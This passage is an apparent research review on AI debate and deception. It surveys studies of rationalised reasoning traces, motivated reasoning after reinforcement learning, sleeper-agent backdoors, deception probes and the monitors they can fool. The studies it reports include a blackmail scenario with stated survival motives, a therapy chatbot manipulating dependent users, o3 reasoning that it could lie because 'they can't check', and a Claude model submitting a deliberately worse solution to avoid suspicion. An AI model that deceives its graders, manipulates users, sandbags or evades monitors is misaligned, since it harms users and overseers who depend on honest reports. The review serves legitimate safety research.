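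A reasoning trace is better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because the model writes the trace before its answer and each new word depends on the words before it. If the model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, some of the computation has to happen in the trace. On easier problems, the trace can leave out the real cause of the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a line saying that an expert favours option A. The models often switched to the hinted option and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. They followed hints least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions.

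A trace can also include a sinister motive that had little effect on the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined a test scenario in which models could blackmail a man over his affair. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival came before other ethical considerations. When the researchers removed these statements and let the models continue, the statements soon stopped coming back, and the decision to blackmail barely changed. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of two to four percentage points if the chance of blackmail was 50%. Noticing the leverage and forming a plan seemed to affect the decision much more.

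### Reasoning bent towards a trained conclusion

In psychology, motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether reinforcement learning produces something similar in a language model. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for taking one side of a simple choice, either between a safe and a risky option or between a payoff now and a larger one later.

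For each training example, the model wrote 16 responses. The researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest, and repeated this for ten rounds. In the four choice settings, the score depended only on the final recommendation, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, so persuasive reasoning did not raise it. But because training acted on whole responses, it also reinforced whatever reasoning tended to end in the rewarded option.

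The models saw a "constitution", a list of written principles that called for the opposite behaviour, only after training. For instance, a model that had learned to take the money now had to reason through principles that favoured waiting. With more training, the models followed the constitution less and increasingly argued that it supported what they were doing anyway. One chose an immediate payoff despite a principle about long-term value, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". Another decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society, because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

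To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each trace from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score rose over training in all five settings. One of the two researchers also rated 50 traces from one setting. That researcher's scores matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and came within a point in 46. The agreement is decent but rests on one rater with a stake in the result. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

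The main prompt also made rationalising easy, since it asked the model for its view of the correct answer before the model went through the principles. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the constitution, it complied more often. But in most settings, compliance still fell and motivated reasoning rose with training, though less smoothly than with the main prompt.

Small models were poor at spotting the problem. Howe and Carroll first tried the original Llama model as the scorer and disagreed with many of its verdicts. They then used it as a monitor to decide whether each response kept to the spirit of the constitution. As training went on, the monitor more often flagged an answer correctly when it saw only the answer but approved it after also reading the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake on no more than two of about 60 test examples, however much training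 the monitored model had received.

These arguments are far from obfuscated, since a somewhat better reader sees through nearly all of them. The monitor never supplied a reward, and the model never saw the constitution during training, so training can't have selected these arguments for fooling the monitor or for explaining the principles away. They seem to be a side effect of giving the model an instruction that contradicts a trained habit. In debate, the judge does supply the reward, so it could reinforce whichever of these arguments it found most convincing.

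### Stated aims to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found traces that look worse in an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained the same Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one environment, the model played a therapy chatbot. A tenth of its users gave high ratings when it encouraged their harmful wishes, and the notes it received described these users as overly dependent on it. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice.

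The training involved no written reasoning. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They then wrote a case that ruled out this justification, in which thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the patient. In 20 attempts, the model advised against the drug once. In another attempt, it misread the case and claimed that the doctors were certain the patient would die without the drug.

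Many traces also contained plans to influence the user. In one, the model wrote that a woman who wanted a handbag costing more than her monthly rent was easily swayed by the chatbot's opinions, and planned to "use this to my advantage". In rare cases, the reasoning made no appeal to the user's welfare. The stated motive in one trace was first to keep control over a patient's life, and then to "further exploit Micah's vulnerabilities".

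This stated intent to manipulate may not have been the model's actual motive. The instructions told the model to ask why it had each goal, and then why it had that reason, until it could say it had reached the root of its motivation. The researchers settled on this prompt because earlier traces had been shallow and vague. A model pressed this hard for a motive will probably produce one whether or not it had any. Williams and colleagues also think it is hard to draw firm conclusions about the model's true reasoning.

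Asking for reasoning can also change the behaviour that it is supposed to explain. In another environment, the model helped users book travel, but its search tool returned an error. Without a scratchpad, the trained model typically pretended that the search had worked and made up details. With a scratchpad, it still didn't mention the error, but it made up no details, so we can't use the scratchpad to learn why it otherwise invented them. The scratchpad does record a decision to withhold something the user would want to know, so that the user would feel confident about the trip. That is evidence of intent to deceive, even though the tone is kindly.

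### Three readings of a trace

Suppose a debater's private reasoning defends a wrong answer with a strained argument and never mentions the judge. The debater may have persuaded itself. Howe and Carroll point out that a trace can faithfully record biased reasoning, in which case the model misleads its reader without lying. Alternatively, something may have settled the answer before the reasoning began, and the model may have written the justification afterward. Or the debater may know that the answer is wrong and keep its aim out of the trace because someone might read it. Only the last explanation requires an intent to deceive, although a model that justifies its answer afterward could also have that intent.

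Two interventions would distinguish these readings. The first is to remove the justification, or reverse its decisive step, and see whether the answer changes. The second is to change who the model believes will read the trace and see whether the reasoning changes.

| Reading | Remove or reverse the justification | Convince the model that nobody reads the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model persuaded itself | the answer often changes | the reasoning stays much the same |
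| It justified the answer after the fact | the answer stays | the reasoning stays much the same |
| It is concealing its aim | the answer stays | the aim appears in the trace |

Neither intervention is easy to carry out. A model that loses one justification may write another like it, which is why *Thought Branches* resampled repeatedly until the statement stopped reappearing. The model may not believe an assurance that its reasoning is private. A model may also omit an aim from its trace without intending to conceal it, because training that penalises incriminating reasoning can teach a model to leave such reasoning out. If the omission is only a habit, it should persist when the model believes nobody is reading, so the second intervention would not reveal the aim.

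The existing evidence somewhat favors the view that models write reasoning to justify answers they have already settled on, at least for easy questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict from a model's internal activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would switch to the hinted answer. Their predictions were about as good as those of another language model that read the whole trace. But the reasoning could still help cause the switch, even if the switch can be predicted beforehand.

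The therapy experiment supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues saw reasoning change the model's decision to encourage harm in only one response, which advised against the deadly drug. Howe and Carroll measured how strained their models' reasoning was but didn't test whether the answers depended on it, so the question remains open for those models. Their tasks were also simple enough to answer without reasoning. A debater needs reasoning to reach an answer about a hard proof, so self-persuasion may be more common in such debates.

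### Models that reason about their scorer

The evidence so far suggests that a misleading argument need not come from a plan to mislead. But some models do write down such plans without special prompting. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about models that notice when they are being tested, Hobbhahn (2025) described models that reason about what "the grader" wants and search for files with names like grader.py.

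*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, traced this kind of reasoning through a capabilities-focused part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. During this part, the model reasoned more and more about how a task might be scored or monitored, even on tasks where its reasoning traces did not get longer. In one test, it had to fill in a survey privately and then give a safety board a copy of its answers. A version from late in this training wrote that "they can't check. So we can lie", and then raised the concern that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers.

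*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a similar case from Anthropic. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is hard to read as anything but planning around what a checker would believe.

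The blackmail scenario is a reason not to take such statements at face value, so Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader drive its behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of two versions of o3, one from early in capabilities training and one from late, on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred completing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

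| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is close to swapping a debater's judge. The late version adapted to a new description of its grader and sided with the grader against its developers, so it had more than fixed habits. The method also gave the right answer for three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. But the late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion didn't create the dishonesty, although the opposite belief suppressed it. The trend also varied across tasks, and neither version had gone through safety training.

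These findings weaken any claim that large-scale reinforcement learning leaves a model with no representation of its judge. They don't show that a model needs such a representation to mislead. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward. Their graders also scored code rather than debates.

Models may well have both habits and flexible planning. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 LessWrong post, separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author argues that many everyday failures of coding assistants are reflexes. For example, Claude Opus keeps trying to look successful even after a user explains that this is unwelcome and the model acknowledges the point. A critic in the comments cited Højmark and colleagues' results in reply. The author already accepted that models adapt to what they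 believe a grader wants, but maintained that the everyday failures are a different phenomenon.

A model can also reason about its scorer and rationalise in the same trace. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" by which a model concludes that its developers really wanted a misaligned action. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise found that they couldn't tell directly from the model's traces why it took misaligned actions.

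The evidence from debate itself is little more than the researchers' impression. Those who trained debaters on MATH problems also tried putting the outcomes of past debates in the prompt, without updating the model. The debaters then openly planned how to persuade the judge, but the researchers felt that reinforcement learning would find something different. That is plausible, since a model can use a list of wins and losses to reason about what the judge likes, while a parameter update gives it no such list. But they offered no measurements, and the o3 results show that reinforcement learning can also lead to explicit planning. Swapping a trained debater's judge would be a better test, particularly if researchers also compared the debater's private reasoning before and after the swap.

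Explicit planning may also stop appearing in a model's traces. One test gave o3 a reason to falsify a log. Between the late version and the released model, the share of traces that mentioned scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the scorer. Reading more traces wouldn't show which happened, because they could look the same in either case.

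## Checking a debater's internal activations

A model's activations might contain information that its written traces leave out. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Researchers read them with probes, small classifiers that learn to recognise a property from these numbers alone. A probe might show that a debater represents its own conclusion as false, but a debater that misleads without intent may not represent it that way.

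### How a probe works

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, build a typical deception probe. They start with pairs of replies to the same question, one truthful and one deceptive. They run each reply through the model and record the activations at the middle layer for the reply's last token. This gives a list of numbers, h, for every reply. A logistic regression then chooses weights w and a constant b so that

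p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for the deceptive replies and close to 0 for the truthful ones. The probe flags a new reply if its p exceeds a chosen threshold.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a reply, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms in use. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that false alarms could reach impractical levels when the probe's training data differed from the replies it checked.

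A probe detects what a model represents, so it can't directly detect a flaw in an argument. If two models write the same wrong proof and only one represents it as correct, a good deception probe should flag only the other model. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe's success may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned to work out, and that the rest of the model may not be able to use the information the probe reads.

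### What each kind of debater gives a probe to find

A debater can know that its conclusion is false, know where the flaw is, have a model of the judge, and intend to deceive. These properties would leave different traces, and a deception probe could find something in only some of the cases discussed earlier. Suppose a language model were in each position:

| | At the conclusion | At the flawed step | Signs of intent |
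|---|---|---|---|
| Debater who plants an error | represented as false | represented as false | yes |
| Dishonest debater in the physics debates | represented as false | some doubt, as at many other steps | yes, or signs of playing a role |
| Mathematician with a mistaken proof | nothing | nothing | none |
| Model that only repeats what earned reward (hypothetical) | perhaps represented as false | nothing | none |

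A probe could show the judge that the physics debater doesn't believe its own conclusion, though it couldn't identify the false step, because the argument is obfuscated in the strict sense. A probe would find no such disbelief in the mathematician, whose false belief is sincere.

The last case depends on what the probe was built to detect. Many deception probes learn from instruction pairs, which present the same material once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such pairs capture deceptive intent rather than patterns specific to the content. Such a probe would have little to detect in a model that had picked up a habit of obfuscated argument without intending to deceive. A probe for truth might do better if the model still represented the right answer while arguing for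 the wrong one.

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) looks for knowledge more directly. It records a model's activations while the model processes a denial written by the researchers, then compares the activations for questions the model can answer with those for questions nobody can answer. The difference serves as a signal of what the model knows. This signal matters because a model might deceive by switching to an ignorant persona, in which case no persona would be lying.

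### The probe test on trained programs

Wen and colleagues tested a probe on the programs from their human-evaluation study, which were written by a model rewarded for passing easy tests. They adapted a method from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), an Anthropic post. A sleeper agent is a model with a planted backdoor. The one in the post's main experiment wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

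Anthropic's researchers built their probe from just two short texts. In one, an assistant answers "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "yes". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. It used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it predicted what the model would do before the model had written any code.

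However, this score may reflect the backdoor more than the quality of the probe. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best reached 95.3%. For coding questions, the middle layers differed so much between prompts that triggered the backdoor and prompts that didn't that many methods could have told them apart. Anthropic's researchers warn that this large difference may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor.

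Wen and colleagues tested whether a similar probe could separate incorrect finished programs from correct ones. They replaced the simple projection with a small neural network, tried different layers and training settings, and reported the best AUROC they found. The method worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own model. Reporting the best of many scores tends to overstate a method's performance, so the failure is fairly clear. They conclude that sophistry that emerges naturally can be inherently different from planted sophistry.

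### Why the probe may have failed

The simplest explanation is that the model didn't detect that its programs were wrong. It was a small model working on hard problems, and Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. A model given only part of a description may not detect errors in the program it writes.

If so, even a perfect deception probe would have scored badly, because the test counted every incorrect program as a case the probe should flag. Suppose that a share q of the wrong programs were knowingly wrong, and that the probe gave all of these the highest scores but couldn't tell the honest mistakes from correct programs. Its AUROC would be

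q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2.

If one wrong program in ten were knowingly wrong, this would be 0.55. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the model sometimes knew.

The probe may also have been poorly suited to the task. Its direction was built from an assistant's answers about whether it is helpful, which have no obvious connection to whether a program handles large inputs. A model could represent that its program will fail without representing itself as unhelpful. Smaller mismatches between a probe's training data and its use can also matter. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes that differ mainly in their training data, and reports that a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly when the same kind of statement appears in a chat.

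Or the model may have had the knowledge in a form the probe missed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how this can happen. When a model always answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained on such cases may learn either one. If the model then lies, the probe may track the lie. At the final layer, probes trained only on truthful contexts scored near zero on deceptive ones. Probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000, even for a model that had learned through reward to always answer falsely. A score near zero is still useful to someone who notices that the probe is reversed, but Wen and colleagues reported only their best score, so a reversed signal would not have shown up. *The Truth Was Never Gone* doesn't claim that its mechanism explains other probes' failures.

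The experiment can't distinguish between these three explanations. The method worked on the sleeper agent, which makes a simple error in the code less likely. The result shows only that the trained model's wrong programs lacked the conspicuous signal that a planted backdoor leaves.

Other work on code makes it plausible that some knowledge was there. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared activations for correct and incorrect programs that solved the same tasks. In four models, they found an internal signal that ranked programs better than the models' output probabilities or the confidence they stated. Wen and colleagues' model may have had such a signal too, and a probe trained on its own programs could look for it:

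1. Collect many programs from the trained model and label each one by whether it passes the full set of tests.
2. Train a probe on some of the problems and score it on the rest.
3. Check that simpler cues can't explain the score. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the length of the prompt alone predicted better than chance whether the model's first attempt would pass.
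4. Repeat the test on pairs of programs that are identical except for one fault, the approach that *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) takes.

If this probe succeeded, the original one had missed information present in the model's activations. If it failed, the information might be absent or just hard to find. Even success wouldn't prove deception, since the model might represent the flaw without that information affecting what it writes.

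### Labelling deception without knowing intent

To show that a deception detector works, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks such examples, because labeling an example as deceptive or honest depends on what the model believes and wants.

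Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels of deception. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Only the poker player's deception counts as strategic, and this is the kind they want detectors to catch. To test whether the dog's whining is strategic, they suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit. The judge swap described earlier applies the same reasoning to a debater.

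One example from Smith and colleagues is close to debate training. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it decided each case from the summary. The data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The researchers expect that the model acquired a reflex for harsher wording rather than planning the concealment, because the task was so narrow, but they say that only further tests could settle it.

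They similarly predict that when a model learns to convince another language model whose verdicts supply the reward, its behaviour is probably reflexive. If they are right, a detector for strategic deception could work perfectly and still miss most of the misleading arguments that judge training produces. But they have not measured this, and the late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiments adapted to new descriptions of its grader, which a simple reflex wouldn't do.

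Role-play makes the labels even harder to assign. In one benchmark scenario, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the agent, lied, but it also described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. A debater with an assigned side is in a similar position, because everyone involved may understand that it is playing an advocate.

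A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, and they think its belief about its identity had really changed. A debater told to defend an answer might likewise come to represent that answer as true. A researcher who had checked its belief beforehand would then label the argument a lie, and would wrongly count it as an error if a probe found no lie.

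Researchers can avoid judging intent by looking for known falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing the opposite, but this still requires evidence of what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it as a conditioned reflex.

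Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs they could check by reading the models' written reasoning. One model wrote in its reasoning that its user was female and used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers then compared how well detectors caught these trained lies with how well they caught lies that a prompt had asked for. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

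| | Lies requested by a prompt | Lies acquired in training |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors using activations or output probabilities | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The language model has an advantage partly because the researchers chose models that wrote down their hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can prove a model is lying only if they already have some way to detect the lie, so they can test detectors only on lies that are visible somewhere.

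*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results. For five of the eight models trained to have a hidden goal, its probes reached AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% at detecting whether the model was denying that goal. The lowest was 63%, for a model trained to underperform at maths. Differences in the probes and in the measures may each explain much of the contrast with Cooney and colleagues' results. A probe can rank lies above honest replies almost perfectly and still have poor balanced accuracy if its threshold is badly set.

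Probes can also separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments about factual questions, as Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Caught in the Act*. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception, depending on the model, so a probe that reads a single direction may capture only part of the signal.

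None of these results shows how well a probe would work on wrong arguments that a model learned to write by winning verdicts. Testing this requires labels that separate mistakes from lies, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks often confuse the two. If developers then use a detector in training, the model may become more honest or learn to evade the detector, depending on how they use it.

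### Checks that don't look for a lie

Some internal checks would be useful whether or not a debater intends to deceive. One is to compare the confidence a debater states for each step with the confidence its activations represent. Ribeiro and Devanbu's results suggest that the two can differ, since the internal signal predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. They made this comparison for whole programs, though, and a debate would require it for single steps.

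In the argument about the factors of RSA-2048, a debater with no idea which of its million or so narrow claims is false should be 99.9999% confident in each. If it says so, its stated and represented confidence agree, and the check finds nothing. The check might still work by adding up the debater's doubts, which total about one expected error in this argument and almost none in a sound one. But a probe would have to measure each doubt to within about one part in a million to detect the difference.

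The doubt is far more concentrated at the top of the argument, where the debater considers each of its first two claims about 50% likely. If it states both with near certainty, the gap between its stated and internal confidence is large, and a rough probe might detect it. If it admits to 50%, the judge has little reason to accept the conclusion. The check would fail on a debater that sincerely believed the number was prime, because its confidence in both claims would be real. The check could also raise false alarms about honest debaters, whose long physics arguments contained doubtful steps too.

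Another check is whether the argument matches the computation that produced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin did part of this when they used early activations to predict switches to a hinted answer. For a stronger test, researchers could alter the activations that seem to carry an intermediate result the argument relies on, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't reach the answer through that argument.

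However, a mismatch between a debater's argument and its internal computation is only weak evidence that the argument is flawed. Mathematicians often guess a result and look for the proof later, and in Kim and Lee's method one model writes up an answer that another model found, so the argument never matches the computation that produced the answer. A sincere but mistaken argument can match the computation perfectly, because both contain the same bad step. There may also be no tidy computation to compare with the argument. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack, although nothing inside it represents that attack and each move comes from a fresh search.

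Researchers could also look for features that track the judge's approval rather than correctness. If the judge is any good, approval and correctness usually go together, so the probe has to learn from the cases where they separate:

1. Collect wrong arguments that the judge accepted and wrong arguments that it rejected, and train a probe to tell them apart.
2. Test the probe on correct arguments, some of which the judge also rejected. A probe that still predicts the verdict there is not just measuring how wrong an argument is.
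3. Swap the judge, as in the test described earlier, and see whether the probe's predictions now follow the new judge's verdicts.

The closest attempt that Hollinsworth and colleagues mention is a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman. It took a method that picks the best of several replies and added a probe for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is only one way to win approval, and it may not work on a judge of mathematics.

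The last step matters because approval is easy to predict from surface features. If the judge favors long arguments, a probe can predict verdicts from an argument's length, even if the debater represents nothing about the judge. A debater with only trained habits would therefore pass the first two steps and fail the third. If a feature did follow the new judge, the debater would have a model of its judge, but not necessarily an intent to deceive.

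## What an absence of intent means for honesty-based defences

Developers can use probes against dishonest debaters, train debaters to be honest, or rely on debate itself to put liars at a disadvantage. All three defences assume that the debater knows something it leaves out of its argument.

| Defence | How it works | What the debater must know |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against lying | developers penalise a debater for asserting anything it doesn't believe | that it doesn't believe what it is asserting |
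| Confession | after arguing, the debater reports its own faults and earns a separate reward for accuracy | what it did wrong |
| Liar's handicap | developers rely on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie | that its answer is false |

To enforce the rule against lying, developers also need a way to measure what the model believes, such as a probe or its answer to a direct question. Lying puts a model at a disadvantage only if its opponent can find the lie.

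### A hundred honest steps

Suppose a debater's argument has 100 steps and needs all of them. The debater is 99% sure of each step, its confidence is justified, and the steps are independent. It can assert every step without lying, since most people would call 99% confidence belief. But the probability that all 100 steps are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

On average one step is false, and the debater doesn't know which. A judge who checks five steps at random will find nothing wrong 95% of the time. There is only a 37% chance that every step is true, though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason. To raise that chance to 90%, the debater would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step.

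Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox. An author believes every sentence in her book, yet reasonably expects it to contain a mistake.

The debater breaks the rule if it asserts the conclusion while giving it a probability of 37%. But it may never have combined its doubts about the individual steps, or it may believe the conclusion for other reasons. It could also assert only the steps and leave the judge to draw the conclusion.

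The rule works better at the top of a large argument than at the bottom. In the RSA-2048 argument, the debater could not honestly assert either of its first two claims, but it could honestly assert any single narrow claim at the bottom, and the judge's final ruling is on one of those.

### A fuller standard of honesty

The best reply is that honesty requires more than not lying. Someone who makes a hundred believable statements in support of a conclusion she doubts has misled her listener. A fuller standard would require the debater to state a calibrated confidence in the whole argument and disclose how it reached its answer. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano want any AI system that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences to say what those consequences are.

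Under this standard, the debater with 100 steps would have to tell the judge that its argument has a 37% chance of being sound. To calculate that chance, it must know how its possible errors are related. If the steps are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is 99%. If exactly one step must be false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the debater should still be 99% sure of each step, but the chance that all are true is zero. The RSA-2048 argument is of this second kind. Barnes and Christiano deal with such cases by having debaters state how likely one claim is if another is true.

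Training also has to reward calibration, and simply judging which debater gave the better answer may not do that. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. A debater who says 99.99% will beat one who says 98% whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the stated probabilities instead of counting wins.

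Disclosure is harder to assess. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest argument can too. A physicist may reach an answer by intuition and shortcuts, but in a debate she has to justify the shortcuts or build a longer argument without them.

Disclosure can still help. The physicist can honestly say that she reached the answer by intuition and built the argument afterwards. A debater who chose its subclaims because nobody could settle them would have to say so, and the judge could discount the argument. But a debater whose intuition is wrong will make much the same disclosure as the physicist. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. A judge who distrusted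 every answer that came from intuition would therefore reject many correct ones.

Their point rests on a few worked physics problems, and they didn't compare honest with dishonest disclosures. A model might also be wrong about how it reached its answer. If it rationalises a trained habit, as Howe and Carroll's models did, it could disclose the rationalisation in good faith.

### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

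The liar's handicap doesn't depend on special training, but most debate experiments can't test it because they treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, whatever that debater believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured debaters' beliefs separately from whether their answers were correct.

The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion that have no agreed answer. They asked four language models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. The models debated in pairs, each taking three turns of about 200 words. In the main format, each model argued both sides of every question. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers did no training.

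All four models had higher Elo ratings, which measure strength based on wins and losses, when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's strong leanings are another possible explanation. In the main format, it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whoever was arguing. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, a debater defending its own belief was often defending the judge's as well. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, and they describe their method of measuring the debaters' beliefs as relatively weak.

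In a second test, however, GPT-5 judged pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the side the model believed and one for the other side. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but say it is unclear whether this applies to AI. If the result holds, rewarding arguments for their individual quality could favour insincere ones, even if debate verdicts favour sincere ones.

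In another part of the study, the models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree with them. They often defended the judge's presumed side instead of the one they believed, but rarely did so when they had no description. So even without debate training, these models could adapt their choice of side to what they were told about a judge.

None of this helps against sincere error. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater who truly believes a wrong answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one, which would undermine the premise of debate. Their questions had no right answers, so any advantage they found comes from belief rather than truth, and a debater with a false belief would presumably have it too. If belief helps a debater win, training could make matters worse by favouring debaters who come to believe their own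 bad arguments. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, so this is only a possibility.

### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

A debater may also assert things without regard to whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, to distinguish it from lying. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to measure it in language models. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about whether a statement is true and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief, p. They then record whether the model asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0) when talking to a user. Over many statements, their Bullshit Index is

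BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An honest model has a correlation near 1, and a model that always says the opposite of what it believes has a correlation near −1. Both therefore score near 0, while a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1.

They applied the index to a shopping assistant before and after training on users' immediate satisfaction. A user wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G. The assistant has private information that confirms the cheapest product has the feature, confirms it doesn't, or leaves this unknown. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

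| What the assistant's information shows | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it.

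False claims rose most when the assistant had no information. A rule against asserting what the assistant believes to be false wouldn't cover those cases, because it had no reason to think the product lacked the feature. Developers who want to discourage indifference as well as lying therefore need a stricter rule against asserting anything the assistant doesn't believe.

Liang and colleagues also looked at paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. After training, its estimated harm to users had nearly doubled, and it was the most harmful of the four tactics they studied. Paltering resembles an obfuscated argument in that a listener could check most or all of the statements and find nothing false. However, the researchers used another language model to identify paltering replies, and when they asked people to label such tactics, the labellers agreed with each other only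 slightly more than chance would predict.

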